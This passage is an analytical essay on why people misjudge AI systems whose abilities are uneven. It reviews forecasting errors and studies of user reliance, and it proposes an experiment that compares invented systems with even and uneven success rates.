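Training may be partly to blame. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people and AI, cites work arguing that the usual ways of training and testing models reward a confident guess more than saying "I don't know". If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Deducting points for wrong answers would remove this advantage.

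A user can correct steady overconfidence by keeping records. If a model always predicts a 75% chance of success and succeeds 35% of the time, she can read its 75% as 35%. But she still won't know which tasks will fail, which is what the user in Gans's model needs to know. Warnings with an AUC around 0.6 help her only a little with that.

### Other reasons for misjudging AI

People would misjudge AI even if its abilities were perfectly even. Revenue forecasts are a clear example. A company's revenue is a single number, yet the AI Digest participants predicted little more than half of the revenue that three AI companies reached in 2025. Several causes could produce such errors, and each predicts a different pattern:

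| Cause | Errors it predicts | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid change | Underestimates that grow as information gets older | Current results |
| Use of weaker versions | Underestimates of the best systems by people who haven't used them | Access to the best systems |
| Selective publicity | Overestimates after publicised successes, underestimates after publicised failures | A random sample of results |
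| Incentives | Errors in the direction that benefits the person judging | Payment for accuracy |
| Faulty tests | The same error in everyone who relies on the score | A corrected test |
| Assuming human correlations | Overestimates on tasks people find easy, underestimates on tasks they find hard | Results for each kind of task |

Rapid change fits the forecasts from 2021 and 2022 well, because they were mostly too low and some of the forecasters didn't know the latest scores. But rapid change doesn't explain why experts overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a biology laboratory. Change can also be uneven, so someone who remembers a model's old mistakes may still be right about pictures but wrong about arithmetic.

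Karpathy says people disagree about AI because some of them use weaker versions. Nobody seems to have tested whether users of free and paid products agree when they judge the same named model.

Selective publicity can make AI systems look stronger or weaker than they are, because companies announce proofs while social media users share silly mistakes. Of these causes of misjudgement, it probably depends most on unevenness. Except when they show lucky or unlucky single tries, carefully chosen examples can give a very false impression only if a system is much better at some things than others.

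Incentives may affect both the evidence and the people who judge it. Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the strongest claims about AI matching experts come from companies that tested their own systems. One exception is Gemini Deep Think's score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which the organisers certified. But incentives can't easily explain Dreyfuss and Raux's results. Their participants could earn bonuses for accurate estimates and had no obvious reason to want ChatGPT to look better on easy questions and worse on hard ones.

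Faulty tests are different because they can make a correct judgement look wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that 6.5% of MMLU questions have errors in the answer key. A model that always gave the true answer could score as low as 93.5%, and someone who had predicted 99% would seem to have overestimated it.

Readers can overestimate a system even when its score is accurate. METR's best-known time horizons are for a 50% success rate. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis in which the philosopher Toby Ord found that the horizon for an 80% success rate is about a quarter as long. A reader who sees a horizon of eight hours and assumes the system can reliably do a day's work has therefore overestimated it.

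Only the last cause in the table would naturally lead the same people to overestimate a system on easy tasks and underestimate it on hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux found this pattern, which is good evidence that jaggedness itself causes misjudgements. But the participants' errors were about particular questions. Their average estimate was almost exactly right, so the result doesn't show that they misjudged ChatGPT's overall strength in mathematics.

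### Keeping the average fixed

To isolate the effect of unevenness, researchers would have to vary it while keeping average ability the same. Anthis, Cha and colleagues ran the closest experiment so far in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026). They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

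Participants then bid to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The researchers picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. This gives people a reason to bid what they think using the tool is worth. The average bid was 27 cents after one mistake, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the mistakes were on easy diagrams and 25 when on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

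Anthis and colleagues had expected mistakes on easy diagrams to put people off more, and they found a small effect like this on a questionnaire about how useful people expected AI to be. The bids may have been an insensitive measure. A risk-neutral person would bid 45 cents if they expected a 90% chance of success and 25 cents if they expected 50%. Actual bids fell by only 6 cents over the same range of error rates, perhaps because participants had to write their own instructions and doubted that they could. If bids hardly changed with the number of mistakes, we wouldn't expect them to change much with whether those mistakes were on easy diagrams.

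The experiment also can't show whether unevenness makes overall strength harder to judge, because participants saw a summary with the tool's error rate before they bid and so didn't have to work out its average ability. The tool was also about equally uneven in both versions, since it failed at one end of the difficulty range in each. The versions differed in whether its failures matched what people find hard.

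Anthis and colleagues now distinguish how well a system's pattern of errors matches people's expectations from how clearly people can see the pattern. A calculator's abilities are very different from a person's, for example, but most people know what it can do. In their experiment, both patterns were simple and probably about equally easy to notice. A pattern that was harder to notice might have had more effect.

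An older study suggests that people often miss even a simple pattern in an AI's mistakes. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people looked for stalled blood vessels in short videos with help from an AI assistant. Some had an assistant that was better at recognising stalled vessels, and others had one that was better at recognising flowing ones. Afterwards, 72% of users said they did not know what types of errors their assistant made, or were unsure whether they did. Of the 33 people with an uneven assistant, only nine correctly identified where it made more mistakes. The groups were small, and the assistant was not a language model.

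*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a suitable tool for a better experiment, a game in which people sort box-like objects with advice from an AI system. Experimenters can set the system's accuracy separately from the complexity and randomness of its error pattern. Players have no experience with these objects, so they have to learn the pattern from the results.

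A decisive experiment could use a similar game with familiar tasks, so that players also had expectations about which were hard. It would compare three invented systems, each with a 70% success rate overall. One would succeed 70% of the time on every kind of task, and the other two would succeed 95% of the time on half the kinds and 45% on the rest. One of these two would be weak at tasks people find hard, and the other at tasks people find easy. Each player would see ten attempts by one system, without a summary, and estimate its success rate over all tasks and on each kind.

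The ten attempts should come from only two kinds of task, chosen at random, with five attempts at each. This resembles ordinary use, where people give a system the same few jobs repeatedly. A player who reported the success rate she had seen would typically be off by about 14 points for the even system and 21 points for the uneven ones. If each attempt came from a different kind of task, the typical error would be about the same for all three systems, and the experiment would not detect the effect of unevenness.

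If unevenness only adds noise, players' estimates will be more scattered for both uneven systems but right on average. If players also assume that abilities go together as they do in people, they will judge the system that fails at easy tasks least accurately. They will overrate it if they see it succeed at hard tasks and underrate it if they see it fail at easy ones. These errors could cancel out, so the researchers would have to report them separately according to which examples players saw. Another group could see only each system's best results, which should mislead them more about the uneven systems than the even one.

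The systems would be new to everyone and would never change, researchers would know their true success rates, and players would earn money for accurate estimates. None of the other causes in the table could then explain the players' errors. Researchers could later repeat the experiment with real chatbots and use any additional errors to estimate roughly how much those other causes matter.
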